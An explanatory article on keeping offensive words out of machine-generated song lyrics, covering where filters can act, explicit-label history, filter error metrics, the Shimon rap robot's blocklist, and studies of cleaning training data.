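# Filtering offensive lyrics from machine-generated songs in public performance

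## How machines write lyrics and where a filter can act

Lyric filtering is the practice of keeping offensive words and ideas out of songs written by a computer program. The program, called a lyric generator, is usually a language model, which is software that produces text one piece at a time from patterns in existing text. Human songs contain swearing, slurs, sex and violence, so a program that imitates them well will produce these too. Anyone who uses a lyric generator on stage, in a stream or in a public song service therefore has to decide which lyrics to allow and where in the system to filter out the rest.

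### From a collection of songs to a singing voice

In *SongSage*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) continued training a general-purpose language model on 1.8 million song lyrics in English, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, mixed with four times as much other text so that the model would keep its general knowledge. At each step, the model predicts the next word of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a slightly higher probability in future. (Strictly, the unit is a "token", which may be a word or part of one.) Guo and colleagues then added 775,000 examples of specific tasks, including writing new lyrics from keywords.

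To write lyrics, the model makes the same prediction repeatedly, adding one word each time. Suppose a line so far reads "The porch light hums till the". The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It might assign 40% to "morning", 15% to "summer", 10% to "rain", and tiny probabilities to thousands of others, including swear words. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the line, and calculates new probabilities for the next word.

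The random draw keeps every song from coming out the same. It also means that a handful of clean samples proves rather little. If each draw has a chance p of producing an offensive word, then the chance of at least one in n words is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Let p be one in ten thousand. A song of 300 words then has about a 3% chance of containing something offensive, and a concert of twenty such songs has a 45% chance. (The formula treats the draws as independent. In real lyrics one swear word makes the next more likely, so the trouble would probably bunch up in fewer songs.)

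Once the lyrics are written, some systems build the song in stages. In *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026), one module composes a melody for the lyrics, a singing-voice synthesiser performs it, and another module supplies the backing. Other systems use a single model that sings the lyrics directly by predicting sound instead of words. The model in *YuE* (2025) predicts two codes for every instant of the song, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment, because a single code for both let the accompaniment overshadow the vocals and made the words harder to understand. Many recent systems fall between these approaches, with a first model that plans a melody or a score and a second that turns the plan into audio.

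Models that sing directly sometimes get the words wrong. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, report that developers now train song models specifically to avoid "lyric hallucination", in which the voice departs from the lyrics it was given. This complicates filtering because the audience can hear words that weren't in the text that was checked.

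### Five places for a filter

The porch-light line passes five points on its way to the loudspeaker where someone could have stopped it.

The earliest place a filter can act is in the training songs. The model can write about porches and mornings because songs in its collection do, and it would have been much less likely to write this line if the developers had removed every song about porches. Training-data filtering applies the same idea to offensive text, which the developers delete or alter before the model learns from it. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), which describes a system that turns a written request into a song, lists dataset filtering among the system's safety measures.

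The next stage is the user's input. A request for "a quiet song about waiting up at night" is harmless, but many services also let users paste in complete lyrics. The model then only sings them, so it hardly matters how clean its training songs were. Suno, a commercial song generator, warns users that a song may fail to generate if it includes derogatory terms or "excessive profanity". In a live exchange between a human rapper and a machine, the rapper's words serve as the prompt.

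The third point is output filtering, which checks the generated text after the model has written a line and before anyone has heard it. A program may compare the line with a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that cause any text containing them to be rejected, or pass it to a classifier, a trained program that scores the text as a whole for offensiveness. If the line fails, the system can discard it and have the model write another, which is called regeneration. The makers of the rapping robot Shimon tried cleaning the training songs but ended up filtering the output instead.

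After that, the line is audio, which is harder to check than text. A synthesiser might blur "hums" into something else, or the model might sing a word that nobody wrote, and only an audio check can catch these errors. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer built a program that spots listed words in sung audio. In *Detecting explicit content in songs*, they call the results promising but do not consider the program fit to label songs without human help.

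The last filter is a person, such as an operator with a mute button at a concert or a moderator at a song service. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) describe automated systems, user reports and company staff working together. A person can object to a line for reasons nobody thought to write into a program, but can only check lyrics as fast as they can read or listen.

### What people want kept out

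"Offensive" covers several kinds of lyrics that call for different detectors. Profanity is swearing, whether or not it is aimed at anybody. A slur insults people for their race, sexuality or other group membership. Sexual content may contain no rude words. Lyrics about violence can mourn a killing or glorify it, and the glorification is usually what people object to. Hatred of a group depends on what a line means, because polite words can express a wish for a whole people to be gone.

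For *Assessing Fine-Grained Explicitness of Song Lyrics* (2023), two annotators labelled 4,000 English lyrics by hand for strong language, substance abuse, sexual reference, violence and discriminatory language, which included both slurs and hurtful stereotypes. They judged 1,707 of the songs explicit for at least one reason. More than half of the songs labelled for violence had no other label, but 93% of those labelled for discriminatory language also had another, most often strong language. So a filter that looks only for swear words will probably stop many songs with discriminatory language by accident and let many violent ones through.

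Which lyrics a filter should block depends on who is listening. A verse about getting drunk suits a bar but not a primary-school fair. Published rules differ too. The American recording industry's warning label covers depictions of violence, whereas Suno's *Safety Center* prohibits glorifying it, so a murder ballad could deserve the label and still be allowed on the service. *LyricLens*, a system for rating lyrics, replaces the single explicit tag with five audience levels modelled on film and video-game ratings. No filter setting suits every audience, so someone has to decide who a stage show is for before choosing the setting.

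### The explicit label

Record companies and streaming services attach an explicit label to some songs as a warning to parents. The label dates from 1985, when an American campaign group, the Parents Music Resource Center, pressed record companies to warn parents about sexual and violent lyrics. The group had wanted a rating system with separate categories. In her Senate testimony that year, reproduced in The American Yawp's *Statements from The Parents Music Resource Center (1985)*, Tipper Gore said the group had dropped this demand after talks with the industry and now asked for one generic warning, which the companies would apply to their own products.

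They got roughly that in an agreement two months after the hearing, which let record companies decide for themselves what counted as "explicit," according to Michigan Public's *Tipper Gore, Twisted Sister and the fight to put warning labels* (2025). The companies could also skip the warning if they printed the lyrics on the cover. "What's explicit is explicit," the president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) told reporters, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Recording Industry Agrees to Warn of ‘Explicit Lyrics’*.

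The guidelines for labelling explicit songs are deliberately loose. RIAA's *Parental Advisory Logo Standards* (2025) apply to strong language and to depictions of violence, sex or substance abuse when there is enough of it to merit a warning to parents. Only the record label or the artist may decide how much is enough, and they should weigh the context of the words, the expectations of the artist's audience, and whether the music is raucous or soothing. The scheme is voluntary, and no outsider checks the decision, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000). The British version also covers discriminatory language, and the big streaming services have carried the warning tags since 2015, according to *Comparing Automated Methods to Detect Explicit Content in Song Lyrics* (Fell, Cabrio and colleagues, 2019).

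Explicit labels are the main source of ready-made examples for training a classifier to recognise explicit lyrics, but they are noisy. *Assessing Fine-Grained Explicitness of Song Lyrics* examined 4,000 songs, half of which carried Spotify's explicit tag. Annotators found nothing explicit in the words of 471 of the 2,000 tagged songs. Sometimes the tag applied to the whole album or its cover art. Of the 2,000 untagged songs, 178 contained explicit material, most often violence. *SAFE*, a study of 4,104 Spotify tracks, also found flagged songs that fitted none of its content categories. A classifier trained on such tags will learn some of their mistakes, and a high score against them measures agreement with record companies, which only roughly matches accuracy about the lyrics.

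### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a harmless text that it blocks, and a miss is an offensive text that it lets through. Suppose a lyric generator writes 100 lines, of which 10 are offensive, and the filter blocks 12:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 offensive lines | 8 | 2 (misses) |
| 90 harmless lines | 4 (false alarms) | 86 |

Precision is the share of blocked lines that were offensive, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive lines that the filter blocked, here 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 73%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower number, so a filter can't get a good F1 by blocking everything (perfect recall, very low precision) or by blocking only one obvious line.

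Counting correct decisions can be misleading. The filter above gets 94 of 100 right, but a filter that blocks nothing gets 90.

Published F1 scores for lyrics need careful reading because many are "macro-averaged": researchers compute one F1 for finding the offensive texts and another for finding the harmless ones, then average the two. Harmless texts are easy to identify when they make up most of the collection, which raises the average. The filter in the example has an F1 of 73% for offensive texts and 97% for harmless ones, so its macro-averaged score is 85%. Even the do-nothing filter gets a macro-averaged score of 47%. Fell and colleagues report almost the same score, 47.4%, for a dummy program that called every song clean in a collection where about a tenth of the songs were explicit.

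Precision also depends on how often the generator writes offensive lines. If only 10 lines in 1,000 are offensive, the same filter still catches 8 of them. At the same rate of false alarms, it also blocks 44 harmless lines, so precision drops from 67% to 15%.

### What a public performance adds

A song service has time to deal with an offensive lyric. Suno makes new songs reachable only by link unless the user chooses to publish them, and its staff can take a song down later. A record company can issue an edited version. In a live performance, the audience hears the word as soon as it is played, and an apology can't take it back. This makes a miss more serious than a false alarm. A false alarm discards one line that the audience never knew about, while a miss is public and quite possibly on video. The F1 score weights the two mistakes equally, but somebody running a show would normally accept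 a lot of false alarms to avoid one miss, at least as long as the model can replace the lost lines quickly.

The audience is also mixed. Streaming listeners can use the explicit tag to filter what they or their children hear, but everybody in a hall or public square hears the same words. The operator therefore has to choose one standard for all of them, and will probably choose one that suits the most easily offended listener the venue expects.

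The reply also has to come quickly. Savery, Zahray and Weinberg (2020), in *Shimon the Rapper*, measured about 11.7 seconds from when their robot began generating a reply to when it began to rap, or 6.7 seconds if it ignored the human rapper's last sentence. An instrumentalist could cover the gap with a short solo. The system would also have to check the lines and replace any that fail within that time, which leaves very little time for a person to read the lyrics first.

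## The rapping robot Shimon and its list of 28 words

Gil Weinberg, a music technologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the robot Shimon to improvise jazz on the marimba. By 2020 it also had a mouth, a movable eyebrow and a program for writing lyrics. That February his group published a video of Shimon trading verses with the Atlanta rapper Dash Smith. Guinness World Records recognises Shimon as the *First robot to participate in a rap battle*.

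Shimon also released an album that spring, which needed much less filtering than the rap battle. Weinberg's student Richard Savery told IEEE Spectrum in March 2020 that every song on it had parts by a human and parts by Shimon. The singing voice took hours to produce, so people had plenty of time to read the words and drop any they disliked. In a rap battle, Shimon has to reply within seconds, without a person choosing the lines.

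### From the rapper's words to the robot's reply

The system first uses speech recognition to turn the human rapper's voice into text. A program then picks a few keywords from the text. If the rapper says "I run this city from the river to the hill", the keywords might be "city" and "river".

A neural network trained on existing lyrics writes new lines around these keywords and related words. Savery said that, for Shimon's songs, a program given "earth" also generates phrases about "world" and "ocean", and that it produces thousands of phrases before choosing any. Almost any text can be used for training, and Scientific American's *This Robot Can Rap* mentions lyrics by Lil Wayne and JAY-Z, lyrics from other genres, and novels. For rap battles, the team used a large collection of hip-hop lyrics.

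Unusually, the network works with phonemes, the separate sounds that make up a spoken word. English spelling is a poor guide to these sounds. "Tomb" rhymes with "room" but not with "bomb", which its spelling more closely resembles. Written as phonemes, "tomb" is T-OO-M and "room" is R-OO-M, which makes the rhyme clear. The network represents phonemes as "embeddings", lists of numbers that it adjusts during training so that phonemes used in similar ways end up with similar numbers. This lets it learn patterns of sound from the lyrics, as an ordinary language model learns patterns of words. Savery told Scientific American that the way phonemes relate between words is sometimes "more important than the actual meaning of the words."

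The program then selects lines that rhyme. Rap needs rhymes within lines as well as at the ends. It also needs a strong rhythm in the pronunciation, so the system fits the chosen words to the beat. A speech synthesiser then raps them while the robot bobs its head and moves its mouth. The team used a fast commercial voice because rapping doesn't need the wide pitch range that made the singing voice slow.

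In IEEE Spectrum's *It's Robot Versus Human as Shimon Performs Real-Time Rap Battles*, Weinberg gave some lines that the program wrote for the keyword "world", including "Your ex told me she can go world", which uses the keyword but is ungrammatical. Weinberg said the group embraces strange replies because they surprise the human rapper and might push the genre somewhere new. But a program this unpredictable can also produce a slur that its makers didn't expect.

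### The lyrics before censorship

The hip-hop collection was uncensored, and Weinberg told IEEE Spectrum that Shimon's original output was "extremely explicit and oftentimes offensive." He called it "quite an unsettling experience to hear our cute robot using such language." The magazine asked for an example and printed a five-line verse with two words masked. Apart from those words, the verse is a rather gloomy one about love and hating every day, and contains nothing most people would object to. A filter that only recognises swear words would be enough for a verse like that.

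*Shimon the Rapper*, the paper on the system, reports that a script rejects whole pieces of generated text. Weinberg described this less exactly, saying the group "wrote a script to take out offensive words", which could suggest that the script deletes only the words themselves. The team adopted this method after trying to clean the training songs.

### The list

Savery and colleagues began by listing 28 words that Shimon shouldn't say, along with variant spellings. The variants matter because rap lyrics often drop the final g, and a simple program that compares words letter by letter treats "darning" and "darnin'" as different words.

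They stored the list in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. "Damn" becomes "qnza". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the code a second time restores the original word. Anyone can undo it, so it provides no secrecy. Its purpose is to spare people who open the file from seeing a column of slurs. The *rot13* entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang compares it to a "sealed wrapper that the reader must choose to open" and says people on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used it for plot spoilers and jokes that might offend.

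Encoding the list doesn't affect the filtering, because the program can decode the list before comparing it with a lyric, or encode the lyric instead. The code is also less ambiguous than the asterisks that newspapers use, since "uryy" can only mean "hell", while "h\*\*\*" could mean "hell" or "help". *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes how language researchers mask swear words in so many ways that readers have to guess at them, especially if they didn't grow up speaking English.

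According to the same paper, profanity has no clear definition, particularly when a word also has a neutral meaning. So the 28 words are a judgement by a few people in Atlanta about what their robot shouldn't say. Another group could reasonably have chosen 15 or 200. The audience matters too. Before the pandemic stopped the tour, Shimon was due to give concerts in the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and Greece, and one English list probably wouldn't have suited all three.

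### Four ways to use it

The simplest option was to remove every song that contained a listed word and train the network on the rest. This would have cut the collection from 25,000 songs to 7,000, a loss of 72%. In the mixed collection that Fell and colleagues studied, only about a tenth of the songs were explicit. The first figure is based on a word list and the second on explicit labels, but they suggest that this method works much worse for hip-hop than for popular music in general.

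The loss is so large because one word is enough to condemn a whole song. Suppose each song has 50 lines and every line has the same chance q of containing a listed word. The share of songs with no listed word is then (1 − q)^50. Setting this to 28% gives a q of about 2.5%, or one line in forty. In a collection of 25,000 such songs, about 31,000 lines would contain a listed word, and the team would be throwing out 900,000 lines to get rid of them. (Since swearing bunches up, the true number of offending lines would be higher and the waste somewhat smaller.)

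The 7,000 hip-hop songs left over, which contain none of the 28 words, are also a skewed sample and may well differ from the rest in subject, period and style. A network trained on them would learn a milder kind of rap from less text.

The obvious remedy is to cut less. The team considered removing only the offending lines, or the verses that contained them. Software can find a single verse: *Verse Scraper*, a package for programmers, downloads lyrics from the website Genius and splits them into verses by performer. But Savery and colleagues found that these cuts damaged the flow of the lyrics. A made-up couplet shows how:

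> I ran to catch the bus but it was sitting in a jam
> The driver shut the doors and didn't seem to give a damn

If a program deletes the second line, "jam" has nothing to rhyme with. The next line in the song then follows the first, and the network learns from the pair as if a rapper had written them together. After enough such deletions, the network would learn that neighbouring lines in rap often change the subject without warning and don't rhyme. Removing the whole verse keeps the remaining couplets intact, but the next verse may refer to something in the deleted one.

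The team also considered keeping the line and substituting a milder word, but this damaged the flow too. In the couplet, "give a hoot" has the right meaning and number of syllables but doesn't rhyme. A substitute has to match the original's meaning, rhythm and sound, and few words do. Swear words also often fall on a stressed beat or at the end of a line, where a bad substitute is most noticeable.

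So the team trained the network on the full, unfiltered collection of songs. When its output contained a word on the list, they discarded that output and had the network write a replacement. The paper's abstract lists "dataset censorship" among the key technical challenges that the project overcame, although the final method doesn't censor the dataset.

Filtering the output keeps all 25,000 songs and their rhymes in the training collection, and the list is easy to change because adding a 29th word doesn't require retraining. The disadvantage is that the network still writes offensive lines like those in the songs it learned from, and the audience hears any that the list misses. Training on clean text would have made such lines less likely. Other developers have cleaned their lyric collections and accepted the losses, so both methods are workable. The choice was easier for Shimon's makers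 because so little of their hip-hop collection would have survived cleaning.

### Finding time for a replacement

Savery and colleagues had Shimon generate about 3,000 words for each reply. Scientific American describes this figure as a cap on the robot's vocabulary, but the paper gives it as the amount of text generated. When generating that much text, Shimon took 11.7 seconds to reply with the rapper's last sentence and 6.7 seconds without it.

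The robot raps only a small share of those 3,000 words. If a reply has eight lines of eight words, it uses 64 words, or about 2% of what the network wrote. The network writes the extra lines so that the program can choose ones that rhyme and fit the keywords, and losing a few dozen to the blocklist still leaves plenty to choose from. Comparing 3,000 words with a short list takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, so nearly all of the delay comes from other parts of the system.

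Ignoring the last sentence saves five seconds, but rappers often put their best line at the end of a verse, and the robot's reply then can't respond to it. The team was already giving up part of the conversation to save time. A slower filter, such as a second neural network that judged the meaning of every line, would have added to the delay, which would have been harder to justify in 2020 than it is now. This may be part of the reason they settled for a list, though a list is also the first thing most programmers would try.

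Weinberg's lab has since built HearMe, a songwriting app described in Georgia Tech's *Finding the Right Note* (2026). HearMe offers synonyms, rhymes and other ideas line by line while the user writes the song. The user can reject an offensive suggestion before anyone else hears it, whereas only the script checked Shimon's lyrics before they reached the audience.

### What the listeners rated

The team tested the system with a survey in which people watched videos of Shimon and read samples of its lyrics. The 27 participants who remained after exclusions rated lyrics from two networks, one trained on hip-hop and one on heavy metal. The hip-hop lyrics scored significantly higher for coherence, quality of rhyme and enjoyment, meaning that differences of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. Participants also preferred lyrics when they could see the phrase that the network was responding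 to. Savery and colleagues take this as evidence that the replies relate to what the human says, which seems fair. Participants' comments on the robot were positive overall.

None of this tests the filter. The survey didn't ask whether the lyrics were offensive, and the team didn't count misses or false alarms. The comparison also left out the four ways of using the list, so the finding that cuts and substitutions damage the flow rests on the team's own judgement. That judgement is believable, given how rhyme works, but nobody knows how large the damage was or whether an audience would have noticed.

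The researchers also picked the survey samples by hand from three runs of the program. This is a reasonable way to show people what the system can do, but it would be close to useless for judging a filter, because anyone picking samples would pass over a line with a slur in it. The person choosing acts as a second filter, which the robot doesn't have on stage.

A proper test would have people read a random sample of the lines that passed the blocklist. If they find nothing offensive in n lines, the true share of offensive lines among those that passed could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 clean lines, as many as one in ten could still be offensive. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, people would need to read about 3,000 lines and find none offensive.

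### Writing by sound and filtering by spelling

Shimon's network writes with phonemes, and its filter compares spellings. This pairing makes a weakness of word lists unusually easy to see.

In the earlier couplet about the bus, the network has to generate a line that rhymes with "jam". If "damn" is on the list, the filter discards "didn't seem to give a damn", and the network generates another line with the same rhyme. "Dam" has the same phonemes as "damn", D-A-M, so it rhymes equally well. If the new line ends "give a dam", perhaps because somebody typed it that way on a lyrics website, the filter lets it through because the spelling doesn't match. The synthesiser then turns the letters into sound, and the audience hears the line that the filter rejected.

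Adding "dam" to the list as a variant spelling would block this line, but it would also block a harmless line about a beaver dam. A filter that compared phonemes would have the same problem, because neither method can determine which meaning the audience will hear. Shimon's makers already had much of what they would need to build a phoneme filter, since the system works out how words sound in order to rhyme them.

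The team didn't measure how often this happened with Shimon. It was probably rare, because most songs in the collection would spell a swear word in one of a few familiar ways, and the list included variants. A more common problem may have been lines that insult or threaten someone in ordinary words. Rap battles are contests of insults, and the hip-hop used to train a network will include thousands of insults that contain none of the 28 words. The keywords help the network stay on the rapper's subject, so it can produce an insult about something he has just said, but the filter checks only for listed words.

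## Removing offensive text from the training data

Shimon's makers gave up on cleaning their training songs because removing every song with a listed word would have cut the collection from 25,000 songs to 7,000. Other developers have cleaned their training data. How much text they lose depends mostly on how much they remove each time they find something offensive, which ranges from a whole genre to a single word. Models trained on cleaner text usually write cleaner text, but the improvement can be small, and in one set of experiments the cleaner model was harder to correct afterwards.

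### Dropping genres and songs

The crudest method is to leave out a whole genre. *Combining Learned Lyrical Structures and Vocabulary for Improved Lyric Generation* (2018) describes a lyric generator that learned song structure from nine genres, including country, pop and metal. Its developers excluded hip-hop to reduce profanity in the output. This method needs no word list, but it removes clean hip-hop songs and leaves in profane metal songs. Offensive words could also have come from the sixteen classic books the developers used for vocabulary. One was *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which contains a racial slur more than 200 times.

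Judging songs one at a time is more precise. *Song Form-aware Full-Song Text-to-Lyrics Generation with Multi-Level Granularity Syllable Count Control* (2024) used Detoxify, a free classifier, to score lyrics from the website Genius from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning how rude or hateful they are. It dropped every lyric that scored above 0.5. Unlike a strict word list, a classifier can keep a song that contains one mild swear word.

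Bendali, Ferroum and colleagues (2024) showed in *Raply* that a word list, too, can be made more tolerant. They collected songs by 89 American rappers, kept only the English verses, and searched them for more than 1,600 swear words, slurs and variant spellings, finding about 50,000 matches. Only 2,225 songs, at most 15% of the collection, had none, so banning every song with a match would have removed even more of their data than of Shimon's.

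They measured how heavily each song swears instead. Five people had rated every word on the list from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). For each line, Bendali and colleagues added up the ratings of the listed words and divided by the number of words in the line. The average over all the lines is the song's "slur score":

slur score = average over lines of (total severity of listed words ÷ number of words in the line)

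In a verse of sixteen lines with ten words each, one swear word rated 2 gives its line a score of 2/10, or 0.2, and adds 0.2/16, or 0.0125, to the verse's score. Four such lines bring the verse to 0.05. Bendali and colleagues removed only songs that scored above 0.05, so a song with one such word in a quarter of its lines could stay. This reduced the collection from 15,282 songs to 10,748, a loss of 30%. They removed whole songs because they feared, as Shimon's makers had, that cutting lines would break the structure of the lyrics.

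They then trained GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, on each collection and compared the output. The model trained on all the songs had an average slur score of 0.02, and the one trained on the cleaned collection had 0.008. If the offending lines look like those in the example, they fell from one line in ten to one in 25. The chance of at least one swear word in an eight-line reply would then fall from 57% to 28%, which is still far too high for a show that can't have any swearing. The score also comes from the list that Bendali and colleagues used for cleaning, so it misses any word that isn't on it.

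Cleaning the training data doesn't seem to have hurt the rhymes. The team converted the output to phonemes, found the longest run of matching vowels near each word, and averaged the lengths. This "rhyme density" was 0.8 with cleaning and 0.7 without. The whole gain can't be credited to the cleaning, because the human verses in the cleaned collection also rhymed slightly more densely, at 0.65 against 0.6.

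Perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, was worse after cleaning, at 46.3 compared with 41.6. That is roughly like choosing among 46 equally likely words instead of 42. But each model was tested on its own set of songs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. No listeners rated the lyrics.

### Dropping lines, sentences and single words

Removing smaller pieces of a song saves more text but leaves gaps. The gaps matter less if the model only learns from short pieces. Gillick and Bamman (2019), in *Breaking Speech Recognizers to Imagine Lyrics*, built a program that turns instrumental music or birdsong into words. A speech recogniser picks out phonemes that aren't there, and a model trained on song lyrics assembles them into a line. That model learned from separate lines and couplets, so leaving one out doesn't join two unrelated lines, as it would in a whole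 song.

Gillick and Bamman filtered out lyrics that contained words from a public list of profanity. They warned that this could increase bias, because a list may remove more text by or about some people than others. They didn't measure the bias, but other researchers have measured it on web pages.

Developers can also rewrite an offensive sentence instead of deleting it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the two methods on a small general-text collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. A large language model rewrote nearly all of these sentences, keeping their meaning. The model trained on the rewritten text performed slightly better than one trained on the original text, but its bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced the large model's own biases. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance.

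The researchers then deleted the same number of harmless sentences as a check. Performance dropped by the same amount, but bias didn't fall nearly as much. So the performance loss came from having less text, and the lower bias came from removing toxic text specifically. For songs, rewriting would also run into the problem Shimon's makers had with milder substitutes.

The smallest piece is a single word, and developers can keep it in the text while stopping the model from learning to write it. Ordinary training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

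loss = sum over all words of −log P(word, given the words before it)

The training loss is a sum over the words in the text, and a word adds more to it when the model gave that word a lower probability. If the developers leave the offensive words out of the sum, the model isn't trained to predict them, but it still uses them as context when it predicts the words that follow.

In the earlier couplet, "give a damn" rhymes with "jam". The model learns to predict every word up to "give a", skips "damn", and then learns to predict the next line with "damn" still in its input. It misses an example of rhyming, since "damn" was the rhyme, but it doesn't learn anything false, as it would if the developers deleted the line.

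Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Their models became better at recognising toxic text without writing more of it. That could be useful in a rap battle, where the robot has to reply to a human's insult without repeating it.

### What one word list did to the web

The best evidence on what word lists remove comes from C4, a huge collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers have used to train several well-known language models. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes "sex", was first made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

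Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions. Filtering with the list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), but cut its words and word pieces from 198 billion to 156 billion (21%). The deleted pages were therefore much longer, averaging about 1,400 pieces, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A longer text has more chances to contain a listed word, even if it's no ruder than a short one. The same would apply to songs, especially rap songs, which tend to have a lot of words.

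Most of the deleted pages weren't pornography. Dodge and colleagues used a clustering program to sort a random sample of 100,000 by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

The losses also fell unevenly on different kinds of English. A program trained on 60 million tweets assigned each page to the variety it most resembled:

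| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels describe the language of a page, not the identity of its writer, and the program will have made mistakes. Even so, a sevenfold difference between African American and White-aligned English is hard to put down to mislabelling. After the cleaning, only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English. Hip-hop uses a great deal of African American English, so a list like this one would probably take far more from hip-hop than from country or folk. (Classifiers can be biased against dialects too, so replacing the list with one doesn't automatically solve the problem.)

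The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of the pages mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and for "gay" the figure was 36%. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but the filtering also left fewer ordinary discussions of gay people's lives in the training data. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build collections from the web.

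### Seven filters compared

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) later examined how common such methods are and whom they affect. They read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers use word lists or toxicity classifiers. Others block particular websites, ask people to help choose sources, or keep only pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Recent reports tend to include less about filtering than older ones, and many don't mention it.

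Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each sample, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions disappeared when a filter removed the sentences containing them. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from minorities or with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men.

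Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, which explains part of the gap. Whether losing those sentences is a harm depends on what the model is for. A developer making a family-friendly lyric generator might be glad to lose them, but women would still appear less often in the training data.

The filters also removed different kinds of text. The most frequent matches from the C4 list concerned sex, while those from a list of hateful terms included "slave", "blacks" and, oddly, "married to". One classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. The choice of filter therefore determines which kind of offence is removed, even if the developer only meant to remove "toxic" text.

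Filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source did worst at removing offensive text. The one modelled on Wikipedia removed about 15% of all mentions but left roughly nine-tenths of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. Such filters can keep hateful text because it is well written and remove harmless text because it is not. A filter that favours encyclopedia prose would be especially unsuitable for song lyrics.

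### Asking a model what would come next

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, proposed a method that looks for offensive opinions instead of offensive words. They wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of views that they wanted to remove, such as white supremacist slogans. They attached each phrase to the opening of every document and had a language model calculate how likely the phrase was as a continuation:

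score = log P(trigger phrase, given the document)

Suppose the trigger phrase is "Newcomers are ruining this town". It is relatively likely to follow a verse that blames newcomers for crime, and unlikely to follow one about missing the bus. The first verse could therefore get a high score even if it contains no rude words. Developers then remove the documents whose scores exceed a chosen threshold.

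The team applied this method after filtering with a word list, and the final collection was 3.7% smaller than the original. People at the researchers' company checked samples by hand and found that 9.43% of the documents flagged for removal were harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to keep. Of the flagged documents, 83% were harmless and another 6% discussed or argued against hateful views. If the same shares hold for the final cut of 3.7%, the filtering removed only about 35% of the harmful documents, because far more documents were kept than removed.

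The low precision matters little here, since losing some harmless pages does little damage to a web collection. Models trained on the resulting collection produced less toxic text than models trained on data cleaned with only the word list. They also did better on two standard tests of predicting words, though models trained on unfiltered text did best. Ngo and colleagues take these results as a sign that their method leaves a better collection than a word list alone.

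The method has problems with songs. A protest song that quotes a racist slogan could make the slogan very likely and so get a high score. Trigger phrases about politics also worked better than those about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the web collection contained so much news, and anybody cleaning lyrics would want the filter to work well on sexism.

### When toxic training data helped

All of this assumes that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training a series of models, each with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave every model the same amount of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points.

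Adding 4chan text to the training data made the models' output more offensive. The models completed prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups, and an automatic rater scored the completions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more offensive text. The model trained without 4chan data scored 41.4, and the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5.

The order reversed when the researchers used steering, which means shifting a model's activations while it writes. Activations are the numbers a model calculates to predict the next word. To steer a model away from toxicity, researchers record its activations for toxic and harmless texts and find the direction in which the two groups differ. They then push the activations towards the harmless side each time the model predicts a word. Steering does not change the model's stored parameters, so users can adjust the strength of the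 push or turn it off.

| | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, clean data | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| Toxicity, 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Loss, clean data | 2.60 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Loss, 10% 4chan | 2.62 | 2.65 | 2.85 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model that had learned from 4chan was less than half as toxic as the clean one. The two lower rows show the effect on general ability, measured by loss, the average surprise per word on ordinary web text (lower is better). Strong steering raised loss to 3.23 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the clean one. The 4chan model's perplexity, the number of equally likely words it is in effect choosing among, rose from about 14 to about 25, which is a serious loss of fluency.

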